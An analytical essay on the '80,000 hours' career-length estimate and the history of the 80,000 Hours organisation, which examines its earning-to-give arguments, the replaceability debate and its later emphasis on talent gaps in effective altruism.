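# "80,000 Hours": the career-length figure and the organisation named after it

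## What the figure measures and how it became a name

80,000 hours is a round estimate of the time a person spends at work over a career, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good, is named after this figure. William MacAskill, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Oxford, and Benjamin Todd, then studying physics and philosophy there, started the organisation in 2011. It now has more than 50 staff, and over 3,000 people have told it that they changed their career plans because of its advice.

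The organisation came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Members of Giving What We Can, an older part of that movement, pledge at least 10% of their income to charity. MacAskill, who set up the group with the philosopher Toby Ord, told the University of Oxford that it launched on 14 November 2009. Ord used to give a talk arguing that the best charities achieve up to a thousand times as much per pound as others. Todd heard the talk as a student, signed the pledge about a week later, and came to suspect that if charities differ that much, jobs might too.

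The organisation's early advice became known for recommending well-paid work and large donations. Most of its advice now concerns AI safety, which covers technical, policy and other work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Much of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### The arithmetic

The multiplication is correct, and all three factors are round numbers. Todd has also used different factors: in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How to use your career to have a large impact* (2021), he gave 40 hours a week for 45 weeks a year over roughly 45 years, which makes 81,000. The total is nearly the same because retiring five years later offsets the five extra weeks off each year. Changing only one factor in the original calculation easily moves the total. An extra week of holiday every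 year removes 1,600 hours, retiring a year early removes 2,000, and working half time for ten years removes 10,000.

Official statistics mostly imply a total below 80,000 hours. *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), from the Japanese labour research institute JILPT, reprints OECD estimates for all workers, including part-timers. In 2016 the average was 1,822 hours in the United States, 1,541 in Britain and 1,396 in Germany, against the 2,000 that the round figure assumes. CBN's *Expected duration of working life in Cyprus at 39.5 years* reports an estimate from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, of 40.2 years for a German working life in 2025. At 1,396 hours a year, the average German career comes to about 56,100 hours, 30% short of 80,000. This is a rough check, because the two inputs are nine years apart and JILPT warns against using the hours to rank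 countries, but a gap of 24,000 hours is too big to be rounding. An American working the average hours would reach about 72,900 in 40 years and would need almost 44 years to reach 80,000.

Forty years is slightly longer than the average working life in the EU. Eurostat's *Duration of working life* (2025) gives an average of 37.2 years in 2024, with 39.2 for men and 35.0 for women. Even if everyone worked 2,000 hours a year, men would on average work 8,400 hours more than women over their careers.

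But the figure may be low for a full-time worker who never takes a long break. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the organisation's current career guide, cites the 2024 American Time Use Survey as showing that an employed adult spends about 42 hours a week at work, averaged over the whole year. That is 2,184 hours a year and more than 87,000 in 40 years. The round figure is best read as describing a full-time career with few interruptions, which is probably what most of the guide's graduate readers have in mind.

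The guide also says that a career takes up roughly a third of a person's waking adult life. That is a fair estimate for the working decades but too high for adulthood as a whole. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has 233,600 waking hours in 40 years (5,840 a year), and 80,000 is 34% of that. Over sixty years of adulthood, from 20 to 80, the share falls to 23%, and for the average German career above it is 16%. A footnote in the guide puts the share at about 40% for people who are currently in work.

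### From High Impact Careers to 80,000 Hours

Todd told the story of the name in a conversation that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022. He was recalling events from eleven years earlier and hedged much of his account.

At a committee meeting of Giving What We Can, Todd mentioned that he was thinking of giving a talk on which careers do the most good, and MacAskill turned out to be planning the same one. They wrote it together and gave it in February 2011. MacAskill took the first half, on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Todd took the second half, on research, government policy and advocacy, and says nobody remembered it. He recalls an audience of 20 to 25, of whom perhaps six changed their careers; the career guide gives the figures as five out of about 30. Richard Batty, who was in the audience, told MacAskill to start an organisation. Over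 the following months, a small group including Todd, MacAskill, Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade began work as High Impact Careers.

Todd hated the name. That autumn the group brainstormed replacements, which he recalls all "sucked" until an early helper called Tom suggested "70,000 Hours". Tom had taken it from the opening line of a draft paper on earning to give, in which MacAskill told readers that they had about 70,000 hours in their career. The suggestion won the group's vote. Todd then asked several people whether 70,000 or 80,000 was better, and a friend who was a professor of poetry was certain that 80,000 was better because of its rhythm. The group rechecked the sum and decided that they could round it up to 80,000, depending on the country and the retirement age. MacAskill edited the paper to match.

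The first digit, then, was chosen more for its sound than on the basis of labour statistics. The figure isn't wrong, since a 50-week year gives 80,000 hours over 40 years, while a 44-week year gives about 70,000. But the average American worker in 2010 worked 1,810 hours a year, which would come to 72,400 over 40 years, closer to the discarded figure of 70,000.

80,000 Hours names the same paper as the inspiration for its name. In the published version, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) wrote that a career typically takes up "over 80 000 hours". The number appears in the second sentence, not the first, and he gives no calculation for it. Todd's account is the only source for the vote and the poetry professor.

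The new name was public by 22 November 2011. That day, MacAskill spoke on BBC radio about bankers who give their money away, and wrote in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a post on the Uehiro Centre's blog, that over 40 people had formed a community called 80,000 Hours. In *New website on careers for optimal philanthropy*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong around the same time, a member of the web team explained that 80,000 Hours was High Impact Careers under a new name, with the same team and message.

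Accounts of the founding give different dates, mostly because they count different events. *History of effective altruism*, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, dates a soft launch to February 2011, the month of the talk. The Forum's separate entry on the organisation gives July 2011. MacAskill's website gives October 2011, about when Todd says the name changed. Some accounts give 2012, because the organisation hired its first full-time team that year. The entry on the organisation also says the name High Impact Careers lasted "a year or so", which is too long, because the group formed after the February talk and the November broadcast came only nine months after that talk.

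### The argument that the name carries

In its launch notice, 80,000 Hours (2011) said that a person typically spends 80,000 hours on a career, and that choosing one that makes the most difference is "therefore paramount". An earlier edition of its guide, *Why should I read this guide?*, called the choice of career "one of the most important" decisions. The current guide goes further and calls it "the most important decision you'll ever make".

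The guide supports this by calculating that if you could use your 80,000 hours 1% better, it would be worth spending up to 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work, on finding out how. The calculation is almost exactly right. Spending 800 hours on thinking leaves 79,200, and if those become 1% more valuable, they are worth 79,992 of the original hours, eight short of breaking even.

This argument does not depend on the exact length of a career. For the average German above, 1% is 561 hours, still 14 weeks of full-time thought. According to the guide, some people have joked that the organisation should rename itself "20,000 hours", because AI could make the next ten years so consequential. 1% of that would still be 200 hours, far more than most people spend on the question.

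The weak point of the argument is the 1% improvement, which the guide assumes. You can't infer from the length of a career that thinking will improve it by 1%, or at all. Suppose a graduate can choose between two careers, and the worse one produces one unit of good per hour. The graduate can toss a coin and start work at once, or spend 800 hours thinking first. The table gives the expected units of good over the whole career.

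| Good per hour in the better career | Coin toss, no thinking | 800 hours of thinking, right 50% of the time | 800 hours of thinking, right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 80,400 | 79,596 | 79,754 |
| 1.5 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 106,920 |
| 100 | 4,040,000 | 3,999,600 | 5,567,760 |

When the two careers differ by only 1%, thinking gives a lower total than flipping a coin, even if it always finds the better career (79,992 units), because the coin finds it half the time without using any hours. The guide's 1% therefore has to be a gain over what the person would have done anyway, and a 1% difference between the options is not enough. If thinking leaves the odds of choosing the better career at 50%, it lowers the total by 1%, however much the careers differ. Thinking raises the total only when the careers differ a lot and it improves those odds. The gain is 7% in the middle row and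 38% in the bottom row. A longer career makes 800 hours a smaller share of the total and multiplies any difference between the options, but it can't create a difference if there is none.

80,000 Hours argues that organisations differ greatly in effectiveness, starting from evidence in global health. Its guide cites a review of 108 health measures in developing countries, the most cost-effective of which provided an extra year of healthy life for about £10 to £20. Britain's health service will pay £20,000 to £30,000 for the same benefit. From differences of this kind, 80,000 Hours infers that ten years at one of the most effective organisations in a field could achieve as much as 1,000 years at a typical one.

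Applying the review's findings to careers is a big step, because the review compared treatments in a field where researchers had already measured the results. The difference a person makes by taking a job also depends on whether the organisation would hire them and how much better they are than the next applicant. A cheap treatment doesn't make their chance of being hired, or their advantage over that applicant, a hundred times larger. The data make it plausible that careers differ widely, but they don't show how widely the careers open to a particular graduate differ.

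It is even harder to tell whether thinking can pick out the better career. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Todd said that outcomes vary widely within a single path and that someone just out of college has to choose with little information about what the work will be like. The earlier edition of the guide says that its writers are rarely more than about 70% confident in their answers, even after more than ten years of research. The last column of the table uses the same figure as its success rate, but the guide's questions are mostly general, and a reader who applies the answers to one life could easily do worse.

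Todd has since qualified the argument. On EconTalk (2026), an economics podcast, he repeated that the name stands for the biggest decision you'll ever make, but a few minutes later called it "a little bit misleading", because a career is really a series of next steps. This lowers the stakes of the first choice. A graduate who takes the wrong job and leaves after three years has spent 6,000 of the 80,000 hours on it, and has probably learned something along the way. The 800 hours, or twenty weeks, might also be used to try a job, which for many people would settle more than spending the same time reading about it.

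## How the figure first supported earning to give, 2011 to 2015

The founders of 80,000 Hours believed that careers differ so widely that choosing one deserves long thought. In the conversation 80,000 Hours recorded in 2022, Todd argued that Ord's thousandfold gap between charities implied a similar gap between careers, because a person could at least go and work for the better charity.

The step is sound for someone who could get either job and would be equally good at both. An accountant who would make either of two equally large charities 1% more productive does a thousand times as much good at the one that is a thousand times as effective. But few graduates have that choice. Suppose a graduate has a one-in-fifty chance of a job at the better charity and would otherwise join the worse one. By applying, she can expect to do about 21 times as much good, or about 11 times as much if she would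 be only half as good at that job.

The thousand is also uncertain. In a 2013 paper, Ord used World Bank data on about 100 health programmes in poor countries, the best of which looked around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. Todd re-examined the data in 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) and found that the top 2.5% of programmes were 52 times as cost-effective as the median but only 11 times as cost-effective as the mean, which is what someone who picks at random can expect. Programmes also tend to top such lists partly because of errors in their favour. In the World Bank data, malaria nets provided 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, but Todd got about 6 using 2022 estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

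He concluded that the best measurable programmes in a field are probably 3 to 10 times better than the mean. He still thought that problem areas, such as climate change and education, often differ by a factor of 100 or 1,000. The *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022) makes a milder version of the original claim, that some of a reader's career options probably have 100 times the impact of others.

Donors face fewer of these problems. They still depend on uncertain estimates, but they can give money to the best charity without getting a job there or having any talent for its work. Large differences between charities are therefore a better reason to choose carefully where to give than to choose a particular job, and this leads easily to the idea of earning more in order to give more.

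### Sophie's choice

MacAskill made the full case for earning to give in "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference", the paper behind the organisation's name. The paper appeared online in 2013 and in print in 2014. He wrote that most people see charity work as the model of an ethical career because it makes a difference. He accepted that standard but argued that taking a well-paid job and making large donations usually makes more of a difference than charity work.

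His example is Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She can work as a doctor in the developing world for an average of $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays an average of $150,000 and donate two thirds of it, which also leaves her $50,000 to live on.

Her $100,000 of donations would pay for two charity workers, one to do the job she turned down and one more. MacAskill calls this the financial discrepancy argument. His fungibility argument is that money can go to the best cause, while a worker has to go where there is a vacancy. He cites the World Bank data for a 60-fold gap between the best health programmes and the median one. His uncertainty argument is that new evidence over the next 30 years will probably change our view of which cause is best. A donor can easily switch from fighting poverty to fighting climate change, but an aid worker would find it hard to move into green technology.

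The replaceability argument is about what would happen if Sophie turned a job down. Charity jobs are competitive, so someone else would do the work almost as well. If she would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, she saves one extra life a week by taking the job. Someone would replace her in the lucrative job too, but would probably donate very little, so nearly all the good done by her donations depends on her.

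MacAskill multiplies these effects. He guesses, conservatively in his view, that a typical graduate could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He also guesses that half the good from her charity job would have happened without her. If that job produces one unit of good, her donations produce 2 × 10 = 20 units, while taking the job herself adds 0.5. Dividing 20 by 0.5 gives his 40-fold difference, which does not include the uncertainty argument.

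| Change to the estimate | Workers funded | Cost-effectiveness of the charity she funds, relative to the one she would join | Share of the good from her charity job that would not happen without her | Advantage of donating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 50% | 40 |
| She donates half as much | 1 | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| Nobody else would fill the charity job | 2 | 10 | 100% | 20 |
| The charity she funds is only three times better | 2 | 3 | 50% | 12 |
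| She could work for the charity she would fund | 2 | 1 | 50% | 4 |
| The first three changes together | 1 | 3 | 100% | 3 |

The result depends most on the tenfold gap between charities. Ten is at the top of the range that Todd later gave for measurable programmes, and using the bottom of that range reduces the advantage to 12. If Sophie could work for the best charity herself, the advantage falls to 4. If, in addition, she could fund only one worker and nobody else would fill her charity job, the advantage disappears.

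The sum also assumes that the people Sophie pays for are as good as she is. If they are only as good as a replacement who does half as much, the advantage falls from 40 to 20. A former GiveWell analyst raised a similar objection in *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited*, a reply to a 2013 article in which MacAskill recommended Wall Street over charity work. The analyst argued that someone who can earn $500,000 a year in finance is usually much more capable than the average charity worker and might achieve more than two or three of them. The replacement might also be much worse, might not exist, or might have to leave equally valuable work. A shortage of good workers therefore weakens MacAskill's case in two ways, because it makes Sophie harder to replace and makes it harder for her to find good people to fund.

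But some people would be better at earning money than at charity work. In a comment on the Uehiro Centre's blog in 2011, an 80,000 Hours member called Ben imagined choosing between raising funds for Oxfam on £30,000 a year and earning £100,000 as a consultant. The consultant could live on £30,000 and use the other £70,000 to pay a far better fundraiser. The Oxfam example and the analyst's objection can both be right, because they describe people with different skills. The 40-fold estimate does not take skill into account.

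### Harm done by lucrative work

MacAskill drew two conclusions. His Weak Claim is that it is typically better to give through a higher-paid but "morally innocuous" career than to work for a charity. A career is innocuous if there is no strong moral reason against it apart from its consequences, and his examples include engineering, pharmacy and private medicine. His Strong Claim is that it is often better to give through a higher-paid but morally controversial career, such as one in petrochemicals or the arms industry, than through a lower-paid innocuous one. Both claims are about which career does more for others, and he left open whether anyone has a duty to choose it.

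The main objection to the Strong Claim is that controversial work hurts people. MacAskill answers with the example of Sophie, who takes a job as a petroleum engineer. If she refused the job, someone else would take it and emissions would be about the same. So nobody is worse off because she took it, and her donations help people.

This answer doesn't cover a trader who speculates on wheat, because her trades may hurt different people from the ones her replacement would have hurt. For this case, MacAskill relies on a principle many philosophers accept, that it can be right to cause harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of a much greater good, as when a driver steers a runaway train away from five people and towards one. The trader would avoid the harm if she could make as much money without it. MacAskill's real example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and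 used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

A commenter on MacAskill's 2011 blog post had asked to join 80,000 Hours as a philanthropic hit man, using the same arguments as the banker. MacAskill replied that a hit man harms people as a means of making money, while any harm a banker does is a side effect. The paper excludes hit men and drug dealers as "reprehensible".

MacAskill sees no reason to think that Sophie would cause more emissions as an engineer at an oil company than her replacement would. This conflicts with his account of charity jobs, in which a charity with good hiring criteria picks her because she is slightly better than the next applicant. An oil company would presumably hire her for the same reason, and a better engineer may well produce more oil and so cause more emissions.

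Measuring the harm is also difficult. The Uehiro Centre's 2015 post on Wall Street careers, *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn't work*, points out that a donor can estimate fairly easily how many lives her gifts save, but can hardly estimate what her trading does to the poor. It quotes Brooke Allen, who had spent over thirty years on Wall Street, as saying that to undo its damage, the mortgage securitisation industry would have to donate "more than they have ever made." His judgement concerns an entire industry in a financial crisis and can't be used to estimate the harm an individual trader does, but it does give her a reason to distrust a calculation that quantifies only the donations.

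In a 2012 exchange with Todd and his colleague Farquhar, the socialist Pete Mills objected that a high earner comes to share the interests of capital and can't campaign against the system without risking their career (*Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*). Todd and Farquhar replied that a donor could be a doctor instead, and that research and advocacy were also options.

### The banker and the aid worker

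Most people first heard a much shorter version of all this. Giving What We Can had won a lot of press coverage with the story of Oxford academics who gave away their money, and 80,000 Hours copied the method. Todd recalls that the group had a poster at Oxford's freshers' fair in autumn 2011 with the question of whether a doctor or a banker had more impact. Niel Bowerman, an early member, pitched MacAskill's draft paper to a university press officer in a pub, which led to the interview on BBC radio's *Today* programme on 22 November. The team built most of the website in one night, too late for people who searched for it to find it.

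In its launch notice, 80,000 Hours told readers to "become a banker" and said that a philanthropic banker might help ten times as many people as an aid worker. In his blog post that day, MacAskill wrote that a banker could earn well over £6 million and, by giving away half, pay for several charity workers. He added that each member of 80,000 Hours could expect to save over 10,000 lives. A banker who gave £3 million would have to save each life for about £300 to reach that total. The former GiveWell analyst later reported that GiveWell's estimate for its top charity was about $2,300 a life, several times the £300 required.

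The presenter, John Humphrys, objected on air that by this logic nobody should work for a charity. 80,000 Hours replied in *Today Show* (2011) that charity jobs attract so many applicants that the campaign was unlikely to cause a shortage. That is reasonable for a small campaign, but it means the advice gets worse as more people take it. Humphrys also asked whether young donors would lose their ideals as they aged. The organisation hoped that a community of like-minded people would prevent this, and in the paper MacAskill also suggests public pledges and legally binding deeds.

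The other careers in Todd's half of the February talk drew little attention. *New website on careers for optimal philanthropy* described the project as an effort to tell the public that a banker or entrepreneur can do more good than an aid worker. Todd says some people even missed the point about donations and thought the claim was that bankers in general do more good. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes a conference in August 2014 where many effective altruists, supposedly the people who knew the organisation best, still saw its staff mainly as advocates of earning to give.

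Todd later called this "a big cost". University talks were already finding people who would seriously change their careers, whereas press coverage brought in few of them and shaped the organisation's image. He thinks the group could have kept earning to give as one option, continued the talks and skipped the press.

The organisation shared the blame with journalists. In a post for 80,000 Hours (2015), MacAskill admitted that the organisation had led with earning to give "as a marketing strategy" and had not pushed back when reporters focused on it. He also wrote that the team used to believe at least a large proportion of people should earn to give in the long term, but by 2015 thought only a small proportion should. So the popular version, though crude, was closer to the early advice than the contents of the first talk suggest.

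### The retreat on replaceability

In July 2015 the organisation also revised the replaceability argument in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. It withdrew two inferences that its early material had sometimes encouraged. One was that the harm done in a job doesn't matter because someone else would do it anyway. The other was that a job at an effective charity achieves little because someone else would take it.

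Both inferences hold only if the replacement would do almost as much as the person who turns the job down, and usually nobody knows whether that is true. The employer might find no one suitable at the same salary, or the best candidate might be much better than the second best. A person who misses out on one charity job may also do good in another. Even if half of a job's large benefit or harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still large. The post adds that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man is about to do so.

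The organisation still held that a person's real impact is the difference between what happens if they take a job and what happens if they don't. It also held that donations are harder to replace than work, because very few people give away 30% or more of their income, but it now called this a relatively weak argument for earning to give. It preferred other reasons: some people are unusually good at making money, donors can switch causes, there is good research on where to give, and well-paid jobs often build skills and contacts for later.

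The revision barely undermines the Weak Claim, because replaceability contributes only a factor of two to the 40-fold estimate. It undermines the Strong Claim more, because MacAskill's petroleum example assumes that someone else would otherwise do the same harm. 80,000 Hours has since gone further. Its *Earning to give* defines the practice as taking work that the donor believes is morally neutral or positive, and advises against harmful jobs even when the donations might outweigh the harm. Its warning example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whom the site once promoted and whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. The replaceability argument hardly applies to him, because he founded the company himself.

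The 2015 post ended with an apology. The organisation feared that its simple version of replaceability had put some people off jobs where they were badly needed, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

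## How "talent gaps" became the main appeal, 2015 to 2021

In November 2015, four months after apologising for its simple version of replaceability, 80,000 Hours published Todd's *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Todd wrote that effective altruists thought too much about moving money to good causes and too little about moving people, which he called "one of the community's more serious mistakes". He suspected that too many people were planning to earn to give and too few were preparing for direct work, which means working on a problem oneself instead of paying others to do it.

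Todd argued that effective altruists had looked for and found problems that money could solve because they had started by asking how to spend money well. A post on the EA Forum had argued that 50% to 80% of the community should earn to give in the long run, because the Against Malaria Foundation needs only a couple of staff and can absorb millions of dollars. But GiveWell recommends that charity precisely because it can use more money and needs few people. Starting from an organisation with plenty of money and too few researchers would lead to the opposite conclusion.

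### What a talent constraint is

Todd defines a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. Such a cause has a talent gap. It also has a funding gap if more donations would produce substantial progress, and many causes have both.

*Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry on the EA Forum, compares two organisations with ten staff each. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has spent a year looking for new staff without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and can't afford to hire the suitable people who have approached it.

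Suppose a suitable researcher costs $80,000 a year and adds ten units of progress at either A or B. At A, which has a talent gap, another $80,000 without a researcher might add one unit, while a researcher whose salary was already paid would add ten. At B, which has no talent gap, the money would also add ten units, because it would hire someone who is already waiting.

Suppose the researcher is choosing between A's job and a well-paid career. The job uses $80,000 that would otherwise have added one unit, so by taking it she adds a net nine. If every $80,000 achieved as much as the last, she would have to donate $720,000 a year to A to match that, but only $72,000 to B. A's talent gap is therefore a good reason not to earn to give for A, but not a reason to stop earning to give altogether if B's work is just as valuable.

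### The evidence in 2015

Much of Todd's case rested on new money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was granting tens of millions of dollars a year. It might eventually give away $8 billion, which would require spending well over $400 million a year. Todd also estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, as they advanced in their careers. He knew of nothing that would increase direct work as quickly.

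AI safety research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had raised large grants but might not find enough good researchers to fill their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for such research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. In biomedicine, 80,000 Hours had asked four professors how much annual funding they would trade for an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions. The main exception was factory farming. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators told Todd that vegan advocacy charities had many enthusiastic volunteers but not enough money to hire them.

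Todd was right about Open Philanthropy. Its grants rose from about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). The tenfold rise in donations from people earning to give looks doubtful, because donations from GiveWell's other donors, not all of whom earn to give, roughly doubled from about $40 million in 2015 to $80 million in 2019.

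The professors' answers are weaker evidence than they look, because especially good researchers are rare by definition and most graduates won't become one. Todd's sample of causes was also biased. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), a podcast conversation with his colleague Arden Koehler, he said that 80,000 Hours had chosen its problems partly because they were short of certain kinds of people. Choosing problems that way will find talent gaps, much as GiveWell's method finds funding gaps.

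### Why not pay more?

Todd thought higher pay would do little to fix the shortage of workers in AI safety, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested in the research. He added, more tentatively, that donors struggle to supervise such work. If they pay computer scientists who don't care about the risks of AI to study those risks, it is hard to tell whether the scientists are making progress or even asking useful questions. Money achieves more when it is spent on malaria nets, because donors can count them.

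Leaders of EA organisations gave more ordinary reasons for not raising salaries in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). One guessed that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by 10% and total costs by 30%. Others mentioned institutional limits on pay or resentment among existing staff, and one wrote that qualified people "just don't really exist." But a few would have raised salaries, and one of them thought many good candidates hadn't heard of the jobs.

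Low pay can also create a talent gap. A commenter on the EA Forum thought this had happened in animal advocacy, where most charities paid badly even by non-profit standards. Todd told Koehler that 80,000 Hours itself paid about £15,000 a year when it began. An employer offering that little can't easily tell whether its trouble hiring comes from a shortage of people or a shortage of money.

### What a recent hire was worth

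80,000 Hours tried to measure the gap by surveying employers. In the first survey, in August 2016, ten of 16 organisations wanted generalist researchers, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017). Larger surveys followed in 2017 and 2018, conducted mostly at a meeting of EA leaders in Oakland, California. They drew 38 and 37 respondents, from Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and more than a dozen other organisations. Three respondents each year came from 80,000 Hours itself.

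80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) mainly asked how much money respondents' organisations would need immediately to make up for a typical recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The 2017 wording was similar. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 4, how much shortages of talent and funding held their organisations back.

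| Answer | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.21 million |
| Talent constraint, average | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Funding constraint, average | 1.1 | 1.5 |

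The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the 2019 survey and used a scale that went up to 5. Jamie Harris, who was drafting career advice for animal advocates, reports averages of 3.8 for talent and 2.4 for funding. If that scale started at 1, these equal 2.8 and 1.4 on the old scale, almost the same as in 2018.

So these leaders consistently felt shorter of people than of money. The dollar figures are much harder to interpret. Todd's team thought that most respondents had spent only a couple of minutes on their answers and had probably made mistakes (80,000 Hours, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, 2019). Still, the sums weren't absurd. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year, or $4 million per employee, so someone who improved its recommendations by a few per cent could be worth millions over three years.

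But a leader might name $3 million because the hire is very valuable or because the organisation has little use for more money. Organisation A would value its researcher at ten times as much as B would for the second reason alone. A recent hire has also already been recruited and trained, unlike a new applicant. And leaders were asked to imagine the person doing no work for anyone, whereas most people who turn down a job do something useful elsewhere.

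Answers to another question in the 2017 survey suggested a smaller gap. The median respondent thought the organisation could do 28% more good if its funding doubled, and 40% more if its pool of applicants doubled.

The valuations are also hard to reconcile with the reluctance to raise pay. 80,000 Hours later gave the example of an organisation with ten staff, each earning $80,000, that raises salaries by 10% to attract one more. The wage bill goes from $800,000 to $968,000, so the new person costs $168,000 a year. Over three years that is $264,000 more than an ordinary hire, which is roughly the 2017 median valuation of a junior employee and about a quarter of the median for a senior one. If a senior hire was worth $1 million, a rise that brought in one more would have been worth the money. Either the leaders doubted that it would attract anyone, as several of them said, or the $1 million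 was too high.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours warned readers not to change their views much because of these sums. But in the same article it told them there was "huge value" in finding out whether they suited such a job, and that if they did, the job was probably their best option.

### Twenty applications

Many readers tried to fill these gaps. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (February 2019), written under a pseudonym, describes how a German medical graduate applied for 20 positions without getting an offer, dropping three of the applications before the end. The applicant had ranked 16th of about 6,000 medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers. As the applicant heard it, the message was that the movement desperately needed people, but "we meant capable people. Not you." The hours listed for all 20 applications add up to 298, more than seven weeks of full-time work, including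 50 hours for one research programme in Oxford.

The post covers one person's job search, in long-term causes and movement building but not global health or animal welfare. Someone who replied to it had spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 and got a place on the Oxford programme. But 80,000 Hours estimated in 2019 that about 20 organisations had only 20 to 40 openings a year combined, and that fewer than 10% of applications succeeded. A commenter on *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), the Forum's version of that year's survey, had already called the situation the "EA talent paradox".

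An organisation can value its staff highly and still be right to turn good people away. 80,000 Hours gave the example of three candidates whose work would be worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and who would each take up $100,000 of a manager's time. The net gains are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing, so the first candidate is worth five times as much as the second despite producing only 36% more, and the third isn't worth hiring.

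It is less clear that such cases should count as a shortage of talent. When Open Philanthropy recruited researchers in 2018, more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs. Todd told Koehler that the foundation gave trials to about 12 people and hired five. He said that with billions of dollars it could have hired more if it had found them good enough, though he admitted he didn't know its reasons. Having too few managers to train new staff would also limit hiring, and more applicants wouldn't fix that. The claim of a talent gap is hard to test if empty posts and rejected applicants both count as evidence for it.

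Other critics objected to treating the whole movement as one labour market. *"EA" doesn't have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, which appeared on the EA Forum by May 2018, gave rough estimates for each cause. Work on poverty needed only about ten more people from the movement but another $86 million, equivalent to 1,720 donors giving $50,000 each. AI needed about 50 people and little money, animal advocacy at least 100 people, and organisations that support the movement itself about 20. These estimates add up to around 180 people, and even several times that number would be small compared with the audience for the advice.

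The estimate for animal advocacy reversed the exception Todd had made in 2015. Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants in the area, said in September 2017 that the balance had "really flipped", largely because the foundation had started funding it. But when Harris and colleagues later asked 12 leaders and recruiters at well-rated animal charities about their bottlenecks, nine chose funding, though most chose more than one answer.

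### The clarification

80,000 Hours had answered much of this criticism before the medical graduate's post appeared. In November 2018, it published a list of nine misconceptions about talent gaps and accepted part of the blame for them. It explained that problems are usually short of people with specific skills, such as machine learning researchers who understand AI safety or managers who can run a small non-profit, rather than of talent in general. The more specific the need, the fewer people can meet it, so a talent gap may mean that most readers can't easily help.

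A talent gap also doesn't make a job easy to get. If a typical employer accepts 1% to 10% of applicants, one that is three times as keen to hire still accepts only 3% to 30%. An employer that would pay a lot to keep a recent hire won't necessarily prioritise hiring, because finding the next person is slow, costly and risky. The organisation still advised people who might suit these roles to consider them before earning to give, but told everyone to keep a backup plan.

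This was a better account of the evidence, but it came three years after the original appeal. Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, thought the new wording could mislead too. In *The career and the community* (2019), he worried that people who heard about a "skill gap" would neglect other parts of career capital, such as contacts and credentials, which also help a person do good later. He also argued that accurate articles weren't enough while the movement's most admired members worked at its own organisations and encouraged others to join them. He didn't blame 80,000 Hours alone. He had once expected to get into AI safety easily, an idea he had picked up mostly from other students.

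In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to the 2015 article warning that it could mislead readers who hadn't read the clarification. By November 2020, Todd thought that "we should probably stop using" the term.

### What the new money changed

Todd's definition compares a worker with a salary and does not depend on the length of a career. Thinking about whole careers helped to change the question from how to spend money to which job a talented young person should take. It also made long training look worthwhile, since someone with 40 years of work ahead can spend five of them learning a rare skill. But careers were just as long in 2011, when the organisation was recommending banking and less money was available. Todd recalled that in 2012 an extra $100,000 would have paid four people at 80,000 Hours. The 2018 clarification dates the shift to 2014, when Open Philanthropy and other large funders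 began to create posts faster than people could learn to fill them.

A long career is also a reason not to rely too much on current shortages. The needs of animal charities changed within two years, which is less time than many of the recommended skills take to learn. The clarification advised people building skills to look 5 to 20 years ahead.

In 2021, Todd returned to the balance between money and people in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* A second note on the 2015 article now points to this piece. He estimated, very roughly, that donors had committed $46 billion to effective altruism, a sum that had grown by 37% a year since 2015. The number of active members had grown by 10% to 20% a year between 2018 and 2020, to about 7,400. He illustrated the surplus of money with round numbers, assuming that donors employ 30% of members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital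 a year indefinitely.

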